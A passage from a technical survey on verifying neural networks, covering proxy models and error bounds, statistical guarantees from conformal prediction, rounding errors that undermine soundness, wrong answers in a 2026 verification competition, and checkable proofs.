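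Suppose the sign of the small loop were reversed, so that x₁ increased at the rate y. From x₁ = 1, the controller would move the state to 1.5 in one step. At 1.5 the network outputs 3, but the proxy x₁ + 0.5, with its error of ±0.5, allows at most 2.5, so the next enclosure would miss a state that the loop reaches.

The remedy takes little computation because the program already has an enclosure of the measurements at each step. It only has to check whether this enclosure lies inside the set on which ρ holds. If not, it has to compute a new bound for a larger set or return "unknown". In the original small loop, the state never leaves the square, so ρ = 0.5 remains valid.

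### How controller error accumulates

Extending the control set at every step accounts for the proxy's error automatically. One could instead analyse the proxy's loop alone and extend the result at the end, but extending it by ρ would be wrong, because ρ limits the difference between two control values, not between two states. The controllers also soon receive different inputs, since their systems are in different states.

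The correct amount follows from a short calculation. Let x(t) be the state with the original controller N and z(t) the state with the proxy P, both from the same starting point, and let d(t) be the distance between them. Suppose that changing the control by some amount changes f by at most K times that amount. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the proxy's loop, f(z, P(z)). The difference between the two rates of change is

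f(x, N(x)) − f(z, P(z)) = [f(x, N(x)) − f(x, P(x))] + [f(x, P(x)) − f(z, P(z))].

In the first bracket both controllers receive the same state, so its length is at most Kρ. The length of the second bracket is at most L·d. The distance therefore grows at a rate of at most Kρ + L·d, and since it starts at zero,

d(t) ≤ (Kρ/L)(exp(Lt) − 1).

This derivation assumes that the controllers read the state continuously. For sampled controllers, the same formula holds if L is the sum of the Lipschitz constant of f in the state and K times the Lipschitz constant of P. The bound also requires ρ to be valid at every state the original system reaches. The program can check this by widening the proxy's tube by d(t) and testing whether the widened tube lies inside the set where ρ holds.

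In the small loop, K = 1, ρ = 0.5 and L = 1. The bound is 0.5 × (e − 1), or about 0.86, after one time unit. After five time units it is about 74, which is useless because the states never leave a square of side 2.

The true distance stays far smaller because the proxy's loop pulls nearby states together. With a controller that reads the state continuously, the distance shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, and the error changes that rate by at most 0.5. The formula then holds with L = −1 and gives 0.5(1 − exp(−t)), which never exceeds 0.5. A proxy is therefore much easier to use in a loop that corrects deviations than in one that amplifies them.

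### A smaller model of the physical system

A neural network can also approximate the motion of a nonlinear physical system. In *Accelerating Safety Verification of Neural Network Dynamical Systems Using Assured Compressed Models*, Shao, Wang and Xiang (2023) compress such a network, compute an upper bound on the difference between the outputs of the two networks, and use that bound to analyse the larger network through the smaller one. They tested the method on a magnetic levitation system and report that it significantly reduces verification time.

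Errors accumulate here too, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If the compressed network has Lipschitz constant L and error ρ, a distance of d between the two networks' predicted states becomes at most Ld + ρ after one step. The guarantee extends only to the larger network. A guarantee about a real magnet would require a separate bound on the difference between that network's predictions and the magnet's motion.

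### Carrying a proof over to an updated controller

Engineers often retrain a controller when new data arrive, and verifying the whole loop again can take a long time. Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, use the old controller as a proxy for the new one. If the old loop stays at least a distance m from the unsafe set for k steps, and the new loop's states differ from the old loop's by less than m, the new loop is also safe for those steps.

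Habeeb and colleagues' condition allows the two controllers to receive different inputs. If the inputs are a distance δ apart, the outputs may differ by at most cδ + ε. When the controllers' outputs differ by at most ρ on the same input and one controller has Lipschitz constant c, the condition holds with ε = ρ. Habeeb and colleagues check the condition directly with a merged network that takes both inputs and outputs two numbers, the distance between the inputs and the distance between the controllers' outputs. Existing reachability tools can analyse this network, but it has twice as many inputs as either controller.

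The physical system in their analysis is linear, with x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). If the states differ by D, the next states differ by at most

‖A‖D + ‖B‖(cD + ε) = gD + ‖B‖ε, where g = ‖A‖ + c‖B‖.

If the difference starts at zero, it is therefore at most ‖B‖ε(1 − gᵏ)/(1 − g) after k steps. If g is less than 1, the difference never exceeds ‖B‖ε/(1 − g). If g is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with k.

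One of their test systems has ‖A‖ = 0.5 and ‖B‖ = 0.4. With c = 1, g is 0.9 and the states differ by at most 2.6ε after ten steps and 4ε at any time. With c = 2, g is 1.3 and the bound after ten steps is already 17ε. In experiments with rocket-landing controllers, the actual differences were always smaller than the bound, and the gap was widest when g was above 1. Habeeb and colleagues consider tighter bounds crucial for transferring proofs in practice.

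### When the proxy leaves out part of the state

The proxies described so far receive the same state as the original. Many robots instead use an encoder, a network that compresses the state or a camera image into a few numbers, and engineers build a barrier function on those numbers. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, ask when such a barrier function guarantees the safety of the real system.

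They give a simple example in which it does not. The state is (x₁, x₂), the encoder keeps only x₁, and the system is safe as long as s = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ is at least 0. Let x₁ change at the rate u and x₂ at the rate x₁ − a·x₂. The compressed model, in which x₁ changes at the rate u, is exact. An engineer might use 1 − x₁ as the barrier. With u = 0 and x₁ = 0.5, the barrier stays at 0.5, which suggests that the system is safe. The true safety depends on a:

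- With a = 0.8 and x₂ starting between −0.5 and 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8. The value of s is at least 0.1, so the system is safe.
- With a = 0.25, x₂ approaches 2 and s approaches −0.5, so the system becomes unsafe.
- With a negative a, x₂ can grow without limit and s can fall without limit.

The model error is zero in all three cases, so no bound on it can reveal the problem. Mootz and colleagues prove that when a is negative, no function of x₁ can serve as a certificate. A monitor that receives only the compressed state and the control cannot detect the failure either, because safe and unsafe runs produce identical signals.

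If the hidden part of the state settles down, a safety certificate for the compressed model can carry over to the full system with a margin. In that case, one theorem guarantees that the true safety value s never falls below −(Gγ/α + D). Here G is the largest slope of the barrier, γ is the error of the compressed model, and α is the rate at which the barrier may decay. D is the most that s can fall below its value at a chosen reference state, among reachable states with the same compressed form. The theorem also requires that the barrier never exceeds s at these reference states. To guarantee s ≥ 0, an engineer must subtract the margin from the barrier and check that the new barrier still meets its condition.

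For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues show that every suitable barrier carries over with a finite margin unless the safety property involves a hidden, unstable part of the motion, in which case none can. These results require some technical conditions, such as a bounded visible part of the state. An engineer can check which case applies from the system's matrices and the safety property before training a controller.

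They also simulated a cart that balances a pole on a track of limited length. Safety depends on the cart's position, but an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed discards it. In two runs with identical compressed histories, the carts crossed opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.

In a further test, Mootz and colleagues trained 30 encoders in the usual way and 30 with an added objective that made the cart's position recoverable from the compressed state. The added objective raised the average model error from 0.96 to 1.29 but lowered the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03. The margin left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the added objective, and for none of the 29 encoders trained in the usual way that kept the cart on the track. They estimated γ and D from sampled states, so these figures can help an engineer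 choose an encoder but do not certify any encoder.

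## Proxy models whose error is estimated from samples

A program can prove an error bound ρ only if it can analyse the original network over the whole input set. This is usually impossible for a controller that reads camera images, because the network is large and the images have no exact formula. Engineers can still run such a network on sampled inputs, measure the gap between its outputs and the proxy's, and extend the proxy's reachable set by a statistical bound on that gap instead of by ρ. The resulting guarantee covers most inputs but not all.

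### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of measured gaps into a bound that a new gap exceeds with probability at most α, which the engineer chooses. It makes no assumptions about the network or how the gaps are distributed. It only requires that the measured inputs and the new input are independent draws from the same distribution.

1. Draw k inputs and measure the gap for each. These gaps are the calibration set.
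2. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest.
3. Compute the rank r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. Use the r-th smallest gap as the bound. If r is k + 1, the bound is infinite.

The rank formula follows from a symmetry. When the new gap is ranked with the k sampled gaps, it is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places. It is therefore among the r smallest with probability r/(k + 1), which is at least 1 − α. By the same formula, a finite bound needs at least 19 samples for α = 0.05 and at least 999 for α = 0.001.

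Take the small network and its proxy x₁ + 0.5. Suppose nine random points of the square give these gaps:

| Rank | Input | Network | Proxy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.58, −0.52) | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | (−0.62, 0.10) | 0 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | (−0.20, −0.35) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | (0.30, −0.75) | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | (−0.81, 0.66) | 0 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| 6 | (0.13, 0.17) | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
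| 7 | (−0.49, −0.88) | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 8 | (0.05, 0.91) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 9 | (0.97, 0.44) | 1.94 | 1.47 | 0.47 |

For α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the bound is 0.41. The proxy's outputs range over [−0.5, 1.5], and extending this interval by 0.41 on each side gives [−0.91, 1.91].

### What the guarantee leaves out

The network's output reaches 2 whenever x₁ = 1, so the extended interval does not contain every output. About 2.3% of the square's points give outputs above 1.91. An engineer who treated the interval as a proof would wrongly conclude that y ≤ 1.95.

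The guarantee also depends on how the inputs are chosen. For random points in the square, the gap is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5, so it is at most 0.41 for 82% of them. On the edge of the square the gap is always 0.5, so the bound of 0.41 fails every time if all inputs in deployment come from the edge, whether by chance or because an adversary picks them there.

A calibration set can miss a rare failure. For the spike network, 999 random calibration inputs usually miss the spike, so a proxy that always outputs 0 usually gets a bound of 0. The proxy's error is within this bound on at least 99.9% of inputs, but ρ is 2.

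The probability 1 − α is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a bound that is too small. With nine samples and α = 0.2, the bound covers less than 80% of inputs for about 44% of calibration sets and less than 60% for about 7%. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation. A more careful guarantee therefore gives both a minimum share of inputs covered and the confidence that the bound covers at least that share.

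### Small proxies for controllers that read images

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) replaces image-based controllers with small networks that take the physical state as input. The original pendulum controller takes a 64 × 64 pixel image and the angular speed. The proxies have two layers of 20 neurons and take only the angle and the angular speed. Geng and colleagues trained the proxies with the distillation method of Fan and colleagues, which keeps both the imitation error and the Lipschitz constant low. The training requires test runs in which extra sensors record the state for each image.

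One small network rarely approximates the original well everywhere, so the program trains several proxies, each for its own part of the set of starting states. If the gap between a proxy and the original is too large in some part, the program divides that part and trains new proxies. If the gap is small but the reachable set is too loose, the program lowers the limit on the Lipschitz constant and trains again.

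They tried two ways to bound the gap, both with α = 0.05:

- The trajectory bound compares the states of the two systems when both start from the same state. Each sample's score is the largest distance between them at any time step. The program extends the proxy's reachable set by the bound at every step.
- The control bound compares the outputs of the two controllers. The program widens the proxy's control range by the bound at each step, before it encloses the motion.

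Each region of starting states had 60 sampled trajectories, so the bound was the 58th smallest score. A whole trajectory must count as one sample because the errors within it depend on each other, and the rank argument requires independent samples.

The property required the system to be in a target set after a fixed number of steps. For example, the pendulum's angle had to be between 0 and 0.35 after 30 steps. Geng and colleagues divided the starting states into small cells and counted a cell as safe if ten simulations from random points in it all ended in the target set. The table shows the share of safe cells that each method certified.

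| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction without a proxy | 65.6% | 46.9% | 67.0% |
| Trajectory bound, several proxies | 79.4% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Control bound, several proxies | 40.5% | 26.6% | 72.4% |
| Control bound, one proxy | 6.0% | 10.5% | 65.5% |

For every method in the table, at least 97.9% of the certified cells were safe. The control bound probably did worse because the analysis adds the worst control error at every step, while the trajectory bound measures the combined effect of the errors directly.

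The control bound, like a proved bound, must be based on the gap between the two controllers at states that the original system visits. Geng and colleagues' pseudocode does this, but their written definition evaluates each controller at a different state.

According to their theorems, the extended set contains every trajectory of the original system from the region with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is invalid because it applies a statement about one random starting state to all starting states at once. For the small network, the extended interval contains all outputs only if the bound is at least 0.5. Random samples practically never give a gap of exactly 0.5, so the probability that the interval contains all outputs is 0 instead of 80%. Conformal prediction guarantees only that a random starting state leads to a trajectory inside the extended set with probability at least 95%.

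Another theorem applies the same 95% to all certified regions together. If 64 regions each had an independent 5% chance of a bad bound, all 64 bounds would be good only about 4% of the time. The 95% still holds for a single random starting state, because that state lies in just one region.

Conformal prediction can also bound the error of a learned model of the physical system. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, add such a bound to the model's prediction at each step and then compute the reachable states. Prediction errors usually grow with time, so a single bound based on the largest error in a trajectory would be needlessly wide for the early steps. Ma and colleagues therefore multiply the error at each step t by a weight wₜ before taking the maximum. If the weighted maximum is at most q, the error at step t is at most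 q/wₜ. They choose the weights on separate data to keep them independent of the calibration samples.

### Surrogates for segmentation networks

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, sky or pedestrian. For an image of 720 × 960 pixels and 12 classes, it outputs 8,294,400 scores. Computing a separate conformal bound for each score would be impractical, because the bounds' failure probabilities add up. To keep the total at 0.001, each bound would need a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, which would take more than 8 billion samples.

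In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) instead use one score for the whole output. They divide each output's error by that output's largest error in a training sample, then take the maximum over all outputs. A bound on this maximum limits the error of every output, which gives a box of possible errors.

Their guarantee depends on the number of calibration samples m, the rank ℓ of the score used as the bound, and the share ε of inputs that may fall outside the set. The share of inputs that the bound covers varies with the calibration set and follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. For most experiments they chose m = 8,000, ℓ = 7,999 and ε = 0.001. If more than 0.1% of inputs exceeded the bound, the probability that at most one of the 8,000 samples would do so is only 0.3%. The set therefore covers at least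 99.9% of inputs with 99.7% confidence.

The method applied directly to the network's outputs gives a box around their average. A surrogate, another word for a proxy, gives the set a better shape:

1. The program runs the original on several thousand training inputs and finds the main directions in which the outputs vary.
2. It describes the training outputs by their positions along these directions and forms their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them.
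3. The surrogate runs the original on an input and moves the output to the nearest point of the hull. The surrogate's outputs therefore always lie in the hull, and no verifier has to analyse it.
4. Conformal prediction gives a box for the difference between the original and the surrogate. The hull extended by this box is the statistical reachable set.

This surrogate is meant to make the errors small, so that the box added in step 4 is small too. It saves no computation on a single input, because it contains the original. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, used a small network or a linear model as the surrogate and computed its reachable set.

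Hashemi and colleagues compared the direct method and the hull surrogate on a toy network with 784 inputs, 60 hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. Both used 200,000 calibration samples, the rank 199,998 and ε = 0.0001, for a confidence of 99.99995%. Of a million new random inputs, 13 gave outputs outside the direct method's box and 12 gave outputs outside the surrogate's set, both fewer than the 100 the guarantee allows. They present a plot of the two sets as evidence that the surrogate's is more accurate, but do not report the areas. Because the network has only two outputs, the test also gives little evidence about the high-dimensional problems for which they designed the surrogate.

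They then tested three segmentation networks with 5 to 15 million parameters on street scenes, chest X-rays and scans of blood vessels in the eye. The surrogate method took 6 to 18 minutes on average, while α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on the same machine. The statistical method counts a pixel as robust if the lower limit for its original label is above the upper limit for every other label.

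In a test on one street scene in which the attack darkened about 41,000 pixels, about 3 of a million random perturbations gave outputs outside the computed limits. The guarantee allows 1,000 in a million. The limits were on average about twice as wide as the range of the sampled outputs.

Here, a "robust" pixel is one that keeps its label for nearly all random perturbations of the image. An attacker does not pick perturbations at random, and the successful attacks may all lie in the 0.1% that the guarantee does not cover. NNV3 includes this method as its statistical mode. According to Tumlin and colleagues, any feature written for the tool's sound mode also works in the statistical mode, so engineers need to check which mode produced a result.

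### Conformal, holdout and scenario guarantees

Engineers can obtain a similar guarantee in other ways. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares conformal prediction with the holdout method and scenario optimisation. In the holdout method, an engineer draws N new samples and counts how many fall outside a finished set. Scenario optimisation searches for the smallest set of a given form that contains all but a permitted number of the samples.

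All three guarantees use the probability that at most k of N samples fall outside a set if the true share outside is ε:

B(k, N, ε) = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. If B is at most β, an engineer can claim with confidence 1 − β that the true share is at most ε. For conformal prediction, k is the number of calibration scores above the chosen rank, which is 1 in Hashemi and colleagues' segmentation tests. Scenario optimisation gives the same formula if the size of the set is the only thing it adjusts. With more adjustable parameters, it needs more samples for the same guarantee.

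| Method | The engineer fixes in advance | The samples determine |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | The set and the confidence | The share that may fall outside |
| Conformal prediction | The shape of the set, the share and the confidence | The size of the set |
| Scenario optimisation | The form of the set, the share and the confidence | The set itself |

Dietrich and colleagues warn against counting the samples outside a set and then using that count to choose the error rate for conformal prediction, a mistake they point out in an earlier study. The bound would have to hold for every possible count at once, which requires dividing β by N + 1. If none of 1,000 samples falls outside a set and β is 0.001, the holdout method limits the share outside to 0.69%, while the corrected conformal bound is 1.37%. The holdout method is therefore better for checking a finished set, and conformal prediction is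 better for choosing how far to extend a proxy's set.

They also show that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation produce the same set when they leave out the same number of samples. Their formula for the ε at which the two guarantees match is less useful, because at any practical confidence level it gives a value below 1/(N + 1), for which the conformal bound is infinite.

### Proxies for a robustness certificate

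A proxy can replace the verification method instead of the network. Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier's answer by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most common label. If that label is common enough, no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result. The method works with any classifier, but it can take 2,000 runs of the network per input.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of these runs with a test that takes little compute, such as checking whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy is above a threshold. A false approval occurs when the test approves an input whose label an attacker has changed. The paper sets the threshold so that the average rate of false approvals over random clean inputs is at most α, whatever perturbation of the permitted size the attacker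 adds to each input.

Unlike an ordinary conformal guarantee, this one also covers perturbed inputs. Smoothing makes this possible because the noise limits how much a small perturbation can change the probability of a false approval. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and perturbations of length up to 0.14, a false-approval rate of 2.7% on clean inputs can rise to at most 5%. The program therefore calibrates the threshold to the stricter limit of 2.7%.

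On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they set α to 5% and obtained these results:

| Method | Certified inputs | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

Of the 51 runs, 50 are for choosing the label and one is for the test. The measured error was 2.29%, well below the limit. Combining the two methods certifies slightly more inputs than smoothing alone because the proxy accepts some that smoothing rejects.

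The guarantee does not apply to any particular image or class, and for a given calibration set the false-approval rate may exceed α. The 5% is a share of all inputs, not of approved ones, so if the test approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approvals could be false. Clean inputs in deployment must come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so the guarantee covers an attacker who chooses the perturbation but not one who also chooses the image.

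### A distilled student with no error bound

Some studies prove properties of a proxy without giving a proved or statistical bound on its error. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) analyses networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. On a given interval, the values of such a polynomial lie between its smallest and largest coefficients. For example, z² between 0 and 1 has the coefficients 0, 0 and 1, so its values lie between 0 and 1. A program can get these bounds from the coefficients without searching the curve, and can tighten them by dividing the interval.

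Given a target set of outputs, BernBRS computes an inner and an outer set of inputs. Every input in the inner set produces an output in the target set, and no input outside the outer set does. It starts with the whole input box and repeatedly splits inputs or neurons where a split should most reduce the gap between its bounds.

Few existing networks use Bernstein activations, so Albool and Shoukry built proxies for two larger systems. One is a student network that imitates a transformer block and the classifier of TinyBERT, a small language model. The other combines a controller with a linear approximation of the motion of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They certified the sets for these proxies and state that they evaluated the connection to TinyBERT and the robot simulator only empirically.

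Suppose the target for the small network is y ≤ 1. The proxy x₁ + 0.5 meets it exactly when x₁ ≤ 0.5, so these inputs form a perfect inner set for the proxy. But the original network outputs 1.5 at (0.5, 1), which is in that set, and misses the target on about 8% of the set. Ten random tests in the set would find none of these failures about 42% of the time.

A proved error bound would fix this. With ρ = 0.5, the program would compute the inner set for the stricter target y ≤ 0.5, and that set is x₁ ≤ 0. The original meets y ≤ 1 at every point in it. For the outer set, the program would widen the target by ρ instead.

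Without an error bound, the BernBRS sets guarantee nothing about TinyBERT or the simulated robot. Albool and Shoukry can report how often the originals agreed with the proxies on the inputs they tested. Testing random samples from a certified inner set with the holdout method would support the stronger claim that, with a stated confidence, at least a certain share of that set leads the original to the target. To claim this for every input in the set, they would need a proved bound on the difference between the proxy and the original.

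## What can make a certificate wrong

A system can fail even after a verifier returns "proved". The result may be false for the program that runs, because of rounding or a bug in the verifier. The proved property may not express what the engineers need. Or the network may satisfy its property while the system around it reaches an unsafe state.

### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but most computers run it with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1, but a 32-bit program that works from left to right gets 0 because it cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it down. If it subtracts first, it gets 1.

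Someone could use this sum, s, to hide a fault. Suppose the small network had a third neuron:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − s).

In real arithmetic s is 1, so the third neuron is off everywhere in the square, and a verifier can prove y ≤ 2.5. On a machine that computes s as 0, the network outputs 3 at (1, 0).

Some verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, but the resulting bounds hold only for the real-valued network. Suppose the deployed program computes s = (1 + 10^20) − 10^20 in 64-bit floating point. It gets 0, because 1 + 10^20 rounds to 10^20. A verifier that subtracts first finds that s lies in [1, 1], which excludes 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that interval analysis and its variants have this weakness, and argues that bounding the deployed program's output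 takes far more computation than bounding the real-valued network's. Szász and colleagues also built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and exploit it, and these misled every verifier they tested.

The real-valued network is in effect a proxy for the program that runs, so the transfer rule applies. In the example ρ is 1, and extending the real-valued outputs by 1 gives an upper limit of 3, which is too high to establish a limit of 2.5. Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually much smaller, and an engineer could allow for them with a margin, but that margin must be based on a proved bound on the rounding error for the hardware and software in use.

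Rounding can also break a property when no one is trying to exploit it. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in real arithmetic, but its 32-bit version can. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the function returns 0.9375 for 15 but about 0.93749994 for 15.0000029.

A direct remedy would be to verify the program code instead of the mathematical function. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools answered correctly for 11% of the examples and incorrectly for 3%, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

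### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v received none.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
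| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals combine false proofs with reports of a violation that lacked a valid counterexample. The second kind is less dangerous and probably explains most of Agate's total. Its developer, David Shriver, found a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and Agate earned no points for any counterexample. The score for a problem set cannot fall below zero, which limits the effect of penalties. NeuralSAT's 94 penalties reduced its score to zero on two sets, but it still finished fourth.

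The organisers can recognise a false proof only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers where they exist, as they do for SAT ReLU, whose networks encode logical formulas. SAT ReLU is also very sensitive to rounding, because the network for a solvable formula reaches y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. This point is on the edge of the unsafe set, so a tiny error in a bound is enough to produce a false proof.

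*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a benchmark of networks with planted violations. Its designers include an attack in the training so that this attack does not find the violations. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Its networks are fairly small, and the designers have to retrain them when attacks improve.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every SoundnessBench property was false, so any reported proof indicated a bug in the tool. But the benchmark could not expose an unsound tool that reported no proofs on it. In 2026, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 properties. One wrong answer put α,β-CROWN behind Vibecheck, although α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and Vibecheck gave 53.

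A tool can also test its own bounds. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie inside the bounds it has computed. If ACT had computed h₁ ≤ 1.5 for the small network, the input (1, 1), where h₁ is 2, would expose the error. Such tests can miss bugs, and ACT still received ten penalties.

### Judging a counterexample

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints by up to a small tolerance. The small network never exceeds 2 on the square, but it outputs 2.00002 at (1.00001, 0), just outside. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, one tool could earn points for reporting this point as a counterexample to y ≤ 2 while another earned points for a correct proof that y ≤ 2 on the square.

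Since 2026, the input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output misses the unsafe set by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that proved the property. This would apply to the input (1, 0) for the property y ≤ 2, because the output there is exactly 2.

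Opposite answers can therefore both earn points, and this seems to have happened. α,β-CROWN earned points on all 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each earned points for 17 counterexamples, so at least one of these was for a property that α,β-CROWN had "proved". Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the reference program also rounds.

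### Different meanings of "safe"

Some tools report "safe" without a proof. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, runs the network on well-spread sample inputs and then searches for the largest and smallest outputs. If the outputs it finds lie outside the unsafe set, it reports that the property holds. Das describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may miss the true extremes.

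SobolBox nevertheless earned points for 204 "safe" answers. On the image generators, it earned points for nine such answers, one more than any other tool. Other tools disproved 12 properties there. SobolBox found counterexamples to ten of them, and its two penalties were probably for calling the other two safe.

NNV and its Python successor n2v can also use conformal prediction, which covers most random inputs but not all. The competition scores a statistical answer the same as a proof, so its results do not show how many of these tools' "safe" answers hold for every input.

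### The case of Vibecheck

Wehbe and Bak built Vibecheck with Anthropic's AI coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines many of the methods described earlier, including zonotopes, star sets, adjustable slopes in the style of α-CROWN, and branch and bound on a GPU. It came second in the main track, where it settled 3,108 problems without a penalty.

Anyone can check the tool's 1,161 counterexamples by running the networks, but its 1,947 proofs depend on code that an AI agent wrote. No other tool refuted any of these proofs, which is good evidence that they are correct, but a false proof would have gone unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample. Tools that use the same methods may also make the same mistakes.

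### Proofs that another program can check

Reading a mature verifier's code is not a realistic way to gain confidence in it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying such a complex, multi-platform library as close to infeasible. The verifier can instead output evidence for each answer, which a much smaller program, the proof checker, then examines.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that when a verifier splits neurons, its proof of safety is a tree with the same structure as its search. Each leaf is a case that the verifier has settled, with multipliers for that case's linear constraints. By the Farkas lemma, linear inequalities have no solution exactly when nonnegative multiples of them add up to an impossible inequality.

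To prove y ≤ 2.5 for the small network, suppose instead that y > 2.5. The search from the section on over-approximation ends in three cases, and each leads to a contradiction:

| Case | Limit on y | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 off | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | ½ for x₁ ≤ 1, ½ for −x₂ ≤ 1 | 2.5 < 2 |
| Both on | y = 2x₁ | 2 for x₁ ≤ 1 | 2.5 < 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | y = x₁ + x₂ | 1 for x₁ ≤ 1, 1 for x₂ ≤ 1 | 2.5 < 2 |

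The checker recomputes the sums and confirms that the cases cover everything, which they do because every split has an "on" branch and an "off" branch. In the first case it must also check the limit on y, which comes from the triangle relaxation and is valid only because x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2. Proofs therefore include intermediate bounds like this one as lemmas.

Checking a single case takes little computation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions, which prevents rounding errors in the checker, and proves that a case with d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. Total checking time still grows with the number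 of cases in the search.

Proof checking has so far worked mainly for small networks. According to *PICID* (2025), only one checker for neural network proofs has been formally verified, and it does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use. PICID combines proofs from Marabou and from a solver for logical formulas into a standard format called Alethe, which existing checkers can read. It clearly outperformed two earlier tools that produce proofs in this format. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a framework in the proof assistant Lean that checks the bounds exported by external verifiers instead of assuming they are correct. The framework by Elboher and colleagues extends the idea to reduced networks, using one proof for the reduced network and another for its relation to the original.

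A checked proof protects against bugs in the verifier but does not remove the rounding problem. A checker that uses exact fractions would accept the proof for the network with the hidden sum s, because the proof is valid for the real-valued network. Statistical guarantees have no comparable checkers yet. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* predicts that such checkers will need formal libraries for probability theory.

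### A defined meaning for queries

A proof is unclear if the query it answers is ambiguous. In the competition, a query consists of a network in the ONNX file format and a property written in a language called VNN-LIB. The first version of this language had no formal grammar or defined meaning, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers came to support incompatible variants. A query could not specify whether its numbers were real or 32-bit. It could also refer to only one network, so engineers who wanted to compare two had to merge them into a file that nobody would deploy, and the verifier analysed that file.

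VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar, declared number types and a mathematical definition of what each query means. A query can also cover several networks or refer to values in hidden layers. For example, to bound the error of the proxy g = x₁ + 0.5 for the small network f, an engineer can declare both, require their inputs to be equal, and ask for an input where f and g differ by more than 0.5. If none exists, ρ is at most 0.5.

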